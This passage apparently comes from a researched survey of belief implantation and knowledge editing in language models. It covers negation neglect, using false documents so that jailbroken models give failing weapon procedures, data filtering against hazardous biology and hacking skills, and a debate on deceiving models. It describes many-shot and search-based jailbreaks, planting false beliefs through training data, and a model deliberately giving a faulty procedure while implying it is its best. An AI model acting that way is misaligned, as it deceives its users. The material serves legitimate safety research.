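Prompted models used the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, but it is designed for single-sentence facts, and the researchers had to break a longer story into pieces to use it. Document training did well on all three tests for most of the facts. Letting a reasoning model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference to its belief.

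The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The researchers could partly predict such failures from the probability that the original model gave to the false answer. This probability alone gave an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

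Belief in more plausible claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief in the least plausible ones kept increasing with more. Training for the same amount on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief in one implausible claim from 80% to 50%. The probe results described earlier also depended on plausibility.

A model should learn a correction at least as well as a plausible falsehood, because the correction fits what the model already knows. This is an inference, since the main experiments implanted only false claims. The training documents should be varied, because greater variety greatly improved the model's use of a claim in answering indirect questions, though it barely affected answers to direct ones. Naming respected institutions in them made no difference. Generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one small commercial model and $16 with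 another, which is affordable for correcting an important medical error but not for correcting every outdated fact.

In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models given document training stated the new belief when asked directly but often didn't use it in practical tasks, so the researchers left out the tag and the ordinary web text that Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from bringing up the claim elsewhere. A developer may therefore have to choose between a correction the model uses too rarely and one it mentions too often.

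*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, were real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the real things from the fictional ones, though their scores on general tests hardly changed. The experiment used only false facts, so it's unclear whether training on documents about a true correction would have the same effect.

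### Why narrow edits relapse

Changing a few weights takes much less compute than training on thousands of documents, and the edited model usually gives the new answer when asked directly. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of updating the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" correctly, but when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the model answered Biden again.

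Edits to Llama 3 8B were tested by putting three kinds of text in front of the prompt. The table includes ROME, an older editing method.

| Method | New answer when asked directly | Old answer after its Wikipedia summary | Old answer after repeating its name | Old answer after a question naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| ROME | 100% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
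| AlphaEdit | 100% | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These rates probably overstate the problem, because the researchers appear to have built the test from cases that had already shown this kind of relapse. But a user could easily write a similar prompt, for example by pasting in an old article about Biden before asking who the president is. Xie and colleagues traced the relapses partly to components in the model's later layers that still carried the old answer, so the edit had hidden the old fact without removing it.

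An edited model may also state a new fact without being able to use it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan. It names Japan when asked for her country, but when asked for her country's head of state, it may name the head of state of her old country. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning taught the new fact at least 97% of the time, but the models correctly answered only about 30% of 213 such follow-up questions. They correctly answered 51% to 54% of comparable questions that relied on facts from their original training.

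The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so they had to find "Japan" internally and then look up its head of state. Shi found that the second step reads the country from the model's middle layers, where fine-tuning had barely changed it. When he inserted the original model's activation for the new country there, accuracy on one model rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. His method, LEGIBLE, therefore adds this term to the training loss:

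$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d(s))-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the activation at layer $t$ after a phrase such as "her country of citizenship", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's activation after reading "This is about Japan". When the term is small, the rest of the model processes the phrase much as it would a mention of Japan. Accuracy on the follow-up questions rose to between 62% and 71%.

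Even so, one of the edited models kept only 66% of its correct answers to the same kind of question about other subjects. That was better than the 42% after ordinary fine-tuning, but losing about a third of those answers is a lot of damage for updating one person's citizenship.

Many of these tests use invented changes, which may make correction look harder than it is. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. This change conflicts with much of the model's other knowledge and can cause failures that a real update would not. A developer who corrects a fact by editing should still test the related questions that users are likely to ask.

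### Surprising facts last and spread

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) studied how long a model remembers an inserted fact while it continues training on other material. Their dataset, Outlandish, contained five paragraph-length facts that conflict with common knowledge, each in 200 wordings. For comparison, they wrote ordinary paragraphs with the same key words and also shuffled the words of the conflicting paragraphs.

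Google's PaLM 8B retained some key words of the strange facts 10,000 training steps after it was last trained on them, even when it had been trained on only ten examples. It lost the ordinary and shuffled paragraphs much sooner.

This is consistent with the finding that implausible claims are hard to implant deeply. The Outlandish experiment measured whether the model could predict a few words in a familiar passage, not whether it would keep asserting the claim when challenged or use it in reasoning. A model can reproduce a strange statement for a long time without treating it as true.

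A newer version of Outlandish has 1,320 texts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, used it to study *priming*, in which a word from a new fact turns up in unrelated answers. After learning a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. They measured this with a ratio:

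$$S_{\text{prime}}=\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k\mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(k\mid T)}\right]$$

Here $k$ is the key word and $T$ is the opening of an unrelated sentence on the same theme. A score of 5 means that the word became five times as likely, on average. Priming was common when the key word's probability in the new text was below about 0.001 before training, and rare when it was higher. This held for three model families.

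A true correction can also be surprising, especially if the model has learned a popular myth. The developer can measure this in advance by checking the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The researchers found two ways to reduce priming by 50% to 95% while the model still learned the new text. They either rewrote the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually or discarded the largest parameter updates.

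### Facts that keep changing

Correcting an outdated fact shouldn't erase the history behind it. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, point out that most editing methods overwrite a model's knowledge without keeping the past version. In one of their examples, Larry Ellison overtook Elon Musk as the world's richest person on 10 September 2025, and Musk regained the title the next day. A developer who updated the model on the first day would have had to update it again on the second, and the model would still need the fact about Ellison to answer questions about the time in between.

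Even training that includes dates can damage historical knowledge. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) further trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on real facts that changed between 2001 and 2023, such as who coached a team. For changing facts not included in this training, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had previously got right. Facts from other sources didn't suffer in the same way. The researchers recommend including historical facts in the training to preserve them.

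Having the chatbot look up facts that change often is usually better than changing the model, but Liu and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval also struggled with questions about such facts. They propose a version that takes the dates of the retrieved facts into account and arranges the facts in order. Training makes more sense for an error that is stable and important, such as advice to take a drug that is no longer considered safe.

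### Teaching a falsehood as false

A developer could also teach the model that a claim is false, instead of only teaching the right answer. Raza and colleagues call this *model immunization*. They paired corrections with 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, and mixed these pairs with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so that the false claims made up 5% of the examples.

Four small open models rejected an average of 76% of new false claims, up from 46%. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 40% to 53%, and their general knowledge hardly changed. A model immunized only against health misinformation rejected 84% of false health claims and 62% of false political ones.

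These results are promising, but the rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that had learned to reject every claim would also do well on it. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an immunized model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all. They also didn't compare their method with training on the corrections alone, so it isn't clear how much the false claims contributed.

Other experiments show that labelling a claim as false can fail completely. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues coined the term *negation neglect* for a model's tendency to learn a claim from documents that explicitly say it is untrue. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reproduced the effect on Qwen3 8B. One set of about 10,000 documents described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In one version, each document began and ended with a strongly worded statement that none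 of it had happened.

The table shows how often the trained models treated the claims as false:

| Subject | Documents without labels | Documents labelled as false | Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The labels made no consistent difference. Penman's remedy, Goggles, is a separate small network that adjusts the training updates so that the model learns the content as fiction, even without labels. Preparing it takes about 190 GPU-hours for each base model and type of label, but it then works on new documents. It has been tested on only one model, which has 8 billion parameters.

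The wording of the label may also matter. In a small experiment reported on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored the label "The document below is false", but believed the claims less when a credible expert denied them or the text was attributed to a known fiction author.

Immunization and negation neglect may be compatible, because the two experiments train on different things. Immunization trains the model to reject a short false claim, whereas the claim fills most of the text in Penman's labelled documents, so the model is mostly trained to predict it. Penman suggests that this imbalance may be part of the cause of negation neglect. He also found that after training on answers to questions about the documents, the model treated the claims as false in at least 95% of answers about Sheeran and the dentist.

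Documents meant to correct the vaccine myth should therefore describe what the studies found rather than retell the myth at length under a warning. If the developer wants the model to recognise the myth, short questions with the correction in the answer are probably safer.

### True claims that someone wants forgotten

Document training changes a model's beliefs deeply, which makes it good for correcting errors but worse for inserting falsehoods. When a second model challenged the false claims, the models trained by Slocum and colleagues often defended them with details from the invented story. In an example from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a model made up an authority for the false claim and dismissed the true one as outdated. A user who remembers the truth and questions the model's answer could therefore become less sure of the truth.

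The model can also repeat the false claim to people who never asked about it. Before the researchers added safeguards, the model trained on the false history of Relyvrio sometimes mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Other false claims could involve real people. One synthetic conversation about baking cakes at 450 °F recommended a real textbook by Wayne Gisslen as a source. This creates the same false-attribution problem as invented song lyrics.

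A shallow substitute would do less of this damage, but it would hide the truth less reliably. The developer can't avoid this tradeoff by writing a more convincing falsehood, because it would mislead more people.

Some requests concern disputed claims, and the person asking may sincerely believe the model is wrong. Raza and colleagues limit immunization to claims that experts broadly agree are false, and want more human oversight for contested ones. For contested claims, the model can describe the disagreement and who holds each view, which doesn't require erasing any knowledge.

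If a court orders a developer to stop a chatbot from repeating a true claim, the chatbot can decline to discuss that claim instead of replacing it with a false one.

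## Hazardous technical knowledge

A refusal is usually enough to stop a chatbot from repeating a fact, because few people will spend an evening trying to get around it. Someone who wants to make a weapon might, and they can learn from each refusal that a prompt failed and try another with almost no effort.

Suppose one prompt in 50 gets past a model's refusals and each takes a minute to write. An attacker who keeps trying will get through in about 50 minutes on average. But if the model then answers with a convincing procedure that fails in practice, the attacker has no reason to write another prompt and may lose weeks of work as well as the materials.

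This argument assumes that the attacker believes the answer and can't easily check it. It also assumes that few other people will receive it.

### Anthropic's demonstration

In April 2025, Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic and two partner organisations tested whether a model would keep giving false answers about dangerous subjects under attack. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model developed by Anthropic, on synthetic documents that gave incorrect information about four topics: making the poison ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail and breaking into a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. Their usual training set was 40,000 documents.

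The trained models still refused direct requests for help, so the researchers used a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. It contained 400 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The models then complied, and almost always gave the false version.

A second attack used a computer search to find a string of characters that makes a model comply. After 250 rounds, the search hadn't worked on the original Haiku. It made the trained models comply, but they gave the false version every time.

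Wang and colleagues treat this second comparison as less interesting because the original model never complied. But it may indicate that the training weakened the model's refusals. The model's score on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, also fell from 0.96 to 0.90. If that score is the share of requests the model resists, its failure rate rose from 4% to 10%. When the model failed to refuse a request on a dangerous topic outside the chosen four, it would presumably give a true answer.

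General abilities stayed roughly the same. The researchers also checked the ricin and methamphetamine models on college chemistry questions and found no decline.

The demonstration covered only four topics, and it measured whether the model gave the false version, not whether an attacker would believe it. The researchers' published example is a Molotov cocktail made with orange juice and crushed mint leaves, and few people would spend much time on that recipe. A more convincing recipe would have to be closer to the real one, so a knowledgeable attacker could correct it more easily.

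The jailbreaks also contained no evidence against the claims implanted in the models. In tests on other implanted claims, models became better at picking the true version after seeing descriptions of both it and the false one. An attacker could try the same thing by showing the model a half-remembered procedure from another source. Wang and colleagues leave several more questions open, including whether attackers could check the model's answers against other sources and whether a model with web search would look up the correct information. Roger, who took part in the study, expected its models to fail his test for implanted facts, described earlier.

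The method's documents about a topic all follow the same false account, so a suspicious attacker who asks the model the same question twice should get much the same answer. A method that trains on several different alternatives, such as AltPO, could produce inconsistent answers that reveal the deception.

### False documents about a whole field

*Deep Ignorance*, which trained models from scratch on filtered data, tested the idea on a much broader target. O'Brien and colleagues expected that if leaving out hazardous biology made a model harder to tamper with, also teaching it wrong biology would make it even harder.

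The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the 24,453 scientific documents that accompany the biology part of WMDP. The *weakly corrupted* version was meant to fool a reader without expert knowledge. It left common knowledge alone but replaced numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms and genes with plausible but wrong ones, including some invented words. The *strongly corrupted* version kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the content with school-level facts about the parts of a cell. In their instructions to Claude, the researchers accepted that the result would be "somewhat nonsensical". They then mixed these documents into the final phase of training.

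The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn hazardous biology when an attacker later trained them on it, at least on multiple-choice questions. Apart from that, O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the documents improved on filtering alone. The documents often raised a filtered model's score on questions about the real science.

The researchers offer two explanations for why training on incorrect biology might improve a model's score on a biology test. The first is that the documents made the models more familiar with the field's concepts, which helped them guess. The test is known to be vulnerable to guessing, since always choosing the longest option gives an accuracy of 46%. The researchers had tried to prevent this by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

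The second explanation is that Claude rewrote each document separately, so the falsehoods didn't form a coherent set of beliefs and created knowledge conflict across a whole discipline. For example, two documents might give the same virus conflicting properties.

The second explanation matters more to a developer considering substitution, because a better test would not solve the problem. It also fits the results somewhat better. If the models had mainly become better at guessing, the one small benefit should not have appeared on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest.

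The two studies differ in so many ways that their results don't really conflict:

| | Wang and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Four specific topics | Hazardous biology in general |
| Model | A finished chatbot that already had the knowledge | Models trained on data without most of it |
| False documents | New ones, all based on one false account per topic | Existing ones, each rewritten separately |
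| Test | Which version the model gives after a jailbreak | How often the model identifies the true answer |
| Result | Almost always the false version | No clear gain over filtering |

A developer can probably replace a few specific procedures. With current methods, there is no good evidence that anyone can replace a whole field.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested training on false answers instead of false documents. They trained two small chat models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, to respond to harmful requests with instructions that sounded plausible but would not work. GPT-4o graded the models' replies under attack for both willingness and correctness, so a useless reply counted in the defence's favour. The training was still largely ineffective. The researchers warn against assuming that results from such small models apply to the largest ones.

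### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering alone did much better. After the researchers removed the multiple-choice questions that were easy to guess, the unfiltered model scored 44% on the rest and the model with the milder filter scored 34%, where chance is 25%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed general knowledge scores, which were 44.7% with it and 45.7% without it.

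The main advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers attacked the models by training each one for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the scientific papers that the test questions came from. The filtered models improved but still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the attack involved more than ten times as much tampering as earlier defences had withstood. For comparison, they tested *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. A small amount of retraining undid it, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons.

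These attacks needed little computing power, about 17 hours each on two graphics processors. An attacker who can run 100 steps of training can probably run 10,000. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much material an attacker would need.

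Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the summaries, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

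This weakness can be useful if the model stays on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get true answers from the same model without making them available to an attacker. A developer who has trained false answers into the model can't separate the two groups so easily, because the false answers are in the weights that all users share.

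### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI applied a similar approach to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model whose weights anyone can download. It removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

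Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the released model with a version trained without them. Each had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the released model solved 81.0%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But they only slowed the growth of the skill and did not come close to removing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. DeepSeek's rival open model solved 85.7%.

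Filtering may have achieved less here than in biology for several reasons. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so the filtering probably came too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for behaviour that needs no such facts. Writing an attack on software requires some of these facts, but it also depends largely on skill.

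False answers would probably be even less effective against hackers. Someone who asks for a program that breaks into a computer can run it and see within minutes whether it works. If it fails, the attacker learns the same thing as from a refusal, and an error message may also show what to fix.

### Why science is a hard target

Testing a procedure in chemistry or biology takes much longer than running a program, so false answers could waste more of an attacker's time. But a false procedure in these fields has to coexist with a lot of true science, so Gu and colleagues doubted that substitution could cover such a field at all.

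Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, describe two difficulties for any attempt to limit what a model can do. First, the same knowledge often has good and bad uses. Virology is essential for developing vaccines, but it can also help someone make a pathogen. Second, a model may rebuild missing knowledge from what remains, a problem Rinberg and colleagues also raised.

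Both difficulties affect substitution. Suppose a developer plants a false reaction in a model that otherwise knows chemistry well. An attacker can ask the model to check each step against general principles, without saying what the product is for. The model may then find the error and suggest a correction. Slocum and colleagues' measurements of belief depth suggest that this is most likely when the falsehood contradicts basic science. A developer could prevent it by falsifying the surrounding chemistry too, but many more people rely on that chemistry than on the original reaction.

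False technical details meant to mislead attackers could also hurt some people with legitimate questions. A doctor treating a poisoned patient may ask how the poison acts and how long the effects take to appear. A laboratory safety officer may ask what temperature kills a microbe. If the developer has changed that temperature, staff might handle live samples believing they are harmless. The experiments on false documents did not test these risks, since they did not involve clinicians or laboratories. The unchanged chemistry scores in Anthropic's demonstration are mildly reassuring, but a college exam is unlikely to cover what a poison specialist needs to know. Wang and colleagues call for more work on nearby harmless topics.

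The false procedure may also be dangerous. Heating or mixing the wrong chemicals can cause a fire or release a toxic gas, which could harm neighbours as well as the person following the procedure. A developer would need an expert to check that the procedure is convincing and that it fails without hurting anyone.

Anthropic's design reduces the risk to legitimate users because the model refuses first. A doctor who asks directly for a dangerous procedure gets an honest, easily recognised refusal, and only someone who gets round the refusal receives the false version. This is much better than training a model to answer everyone falsely. However, it protects fewer people when the weights are public, since anyone can train the refusals away, including a hospital that wants a model to answer medical questions more freely. It also doesn't help with questions the model has no reason to refuse, such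 as the one about the microbe.

### Developers' rules on deliberately worse answers

Deliberately false answers are hard to reconcile with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published rules for its models. Under these rules, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and should not imply that a poorer answer is its best. It may keep its reasons private, but it should say that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

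The same document's general standard of honesty rules out even white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike (quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Honesty is not one of the document's absolute constraints, but Anthropic wants it to work much like one.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version says that by default the assistant should not mislead users, either by making untrue statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

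A model that recognised an attacker and deliberately wrote a faulty procedure would break Anthropic's rule, under which it should refuse openly. The rule applies less clearly to a model trained on false documents. If the training has worked, the model is giving the best answer it has and isn't concealing anything. The developer is deceiving the user, who receives the same false procedure in both cases. Rules about what a model may say don't settle whether its developer may train it this way.

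Wang and colleagues recommend caution about using the technique outside research. If a company uses it in a widely available model, they recommend that the company tell both the public and the model that it has done so, though not necessarily which facts are false.

A public announcement may do less harm here than it would for other targets. If a developer announces that a chatbot contains deliberate errors about a few named poisons, honest users such as doctors know to look elsewhere, much as they would if it refused to answer. Everyone can still trust its answers about tax or history. An attacker also learns that some answers about the poisons are false, but not which ones, and would have to check them all. The announcement does give up the chance of misleading an attacker who suspects nothing.

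### Deceiving the model

Training on false documents also deceives the model, in the sense that the developer presents falsehoods to it as ordinary text. Wang and colleagues note that current models often express discomfort when asked about being taught false knowledge, but they leave open whether models have preferences that deserve moral weight. Their practical concern is that if models come to expect people to routinely alter their beliefs, the models may stop accepting true statements from people at face value.

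Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, went further in a public exchange with Sam Marks, who had proposed the project at Anthropic. Kulveit called the technique a broadly bad idea because it sets developers and models against each other, will make models more paranoid and distressed, and is brittle. He illustrated the brittleness by comparing the models to Communist Party members in the Soviet Union, who learned the propaganda in *Pravda* and could repeat it on the right occasions without necessarily believing it. A model that reflects on its implanted facts may likewise recognise many of them as lies.

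Marks accepted the first two concerns for widely deployed models but not for research. He thought that telling the model about the false information would remove most of the harm. He compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course will contain some false information, so that any student who wants to build a weapon is more likely to fail. He argued that most people would not feel especially wronged by this or stop trusting the professor on other subjects.

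Marks said the evidence on brittleness could go either way. The training uses documents that look like web pages, so it doesn't teach the chatbot to recite a set answer. When the researchers told models about the technique and asked what was true, the models still gave the implanted answers. This is fair evidence against Kulveit's comparison for the models of 2025. It is weaker evidence about more capable models, which might notice that the documents look artificial or that the claims are inconsistent. Kulveit agreed that the question was empirical, but doubted that such beliefs would stay stable as models got better at examining their own thinking.

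Kulveit's reply on disclosure was stronger. A model's original training data unavoidably contains a lot of lies and spam, and users lie to the model as well. But developers choose the data for later training carefully, and it is one of their few channels for giving a model information it has reason to trust. He thinks telling the model that this channel sometimes contains lies gives it grounds to doubt everything the channel carries, rather than restoring trust.

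He also questioned the line between research and deployment. Researchers often want a model to believe that it is in real use during a test, because otherwise they learn little from its behaviour. If only deployed models receive a disclosure, a model that doesn't receive one has a clue that it is being tested. If models can't tell testing from deployment, distrust caused by the research may carry over to deployment.

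Marks conceded part of this and said he was quite uncertain, but he still saw two differences between the cases. First, a deployed model runs in far more copies, so overriding its preferences, if it has any, is worse. Second, developers may one day need a deployed model to believe them, for example if they offer it a deal in return for admitting that its goals differ from theirs. He added that laboratories already tell test models many false things, such as that a user needs help with a math problem to rob a bank.

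He then asked Kulveit whether a narrower deception would make a model trust people less on other subjects. In this case, a developer would add realistic virology textbooks with false content to the original training data, tell the model so, and assure it that no other data was deliberately misleading. This version meets some of Kulveit's objections because it does not change later training and limits the deception to one field. It would still depend on the model believing the assurance, which comes from the same people who wrote the false textbooks.
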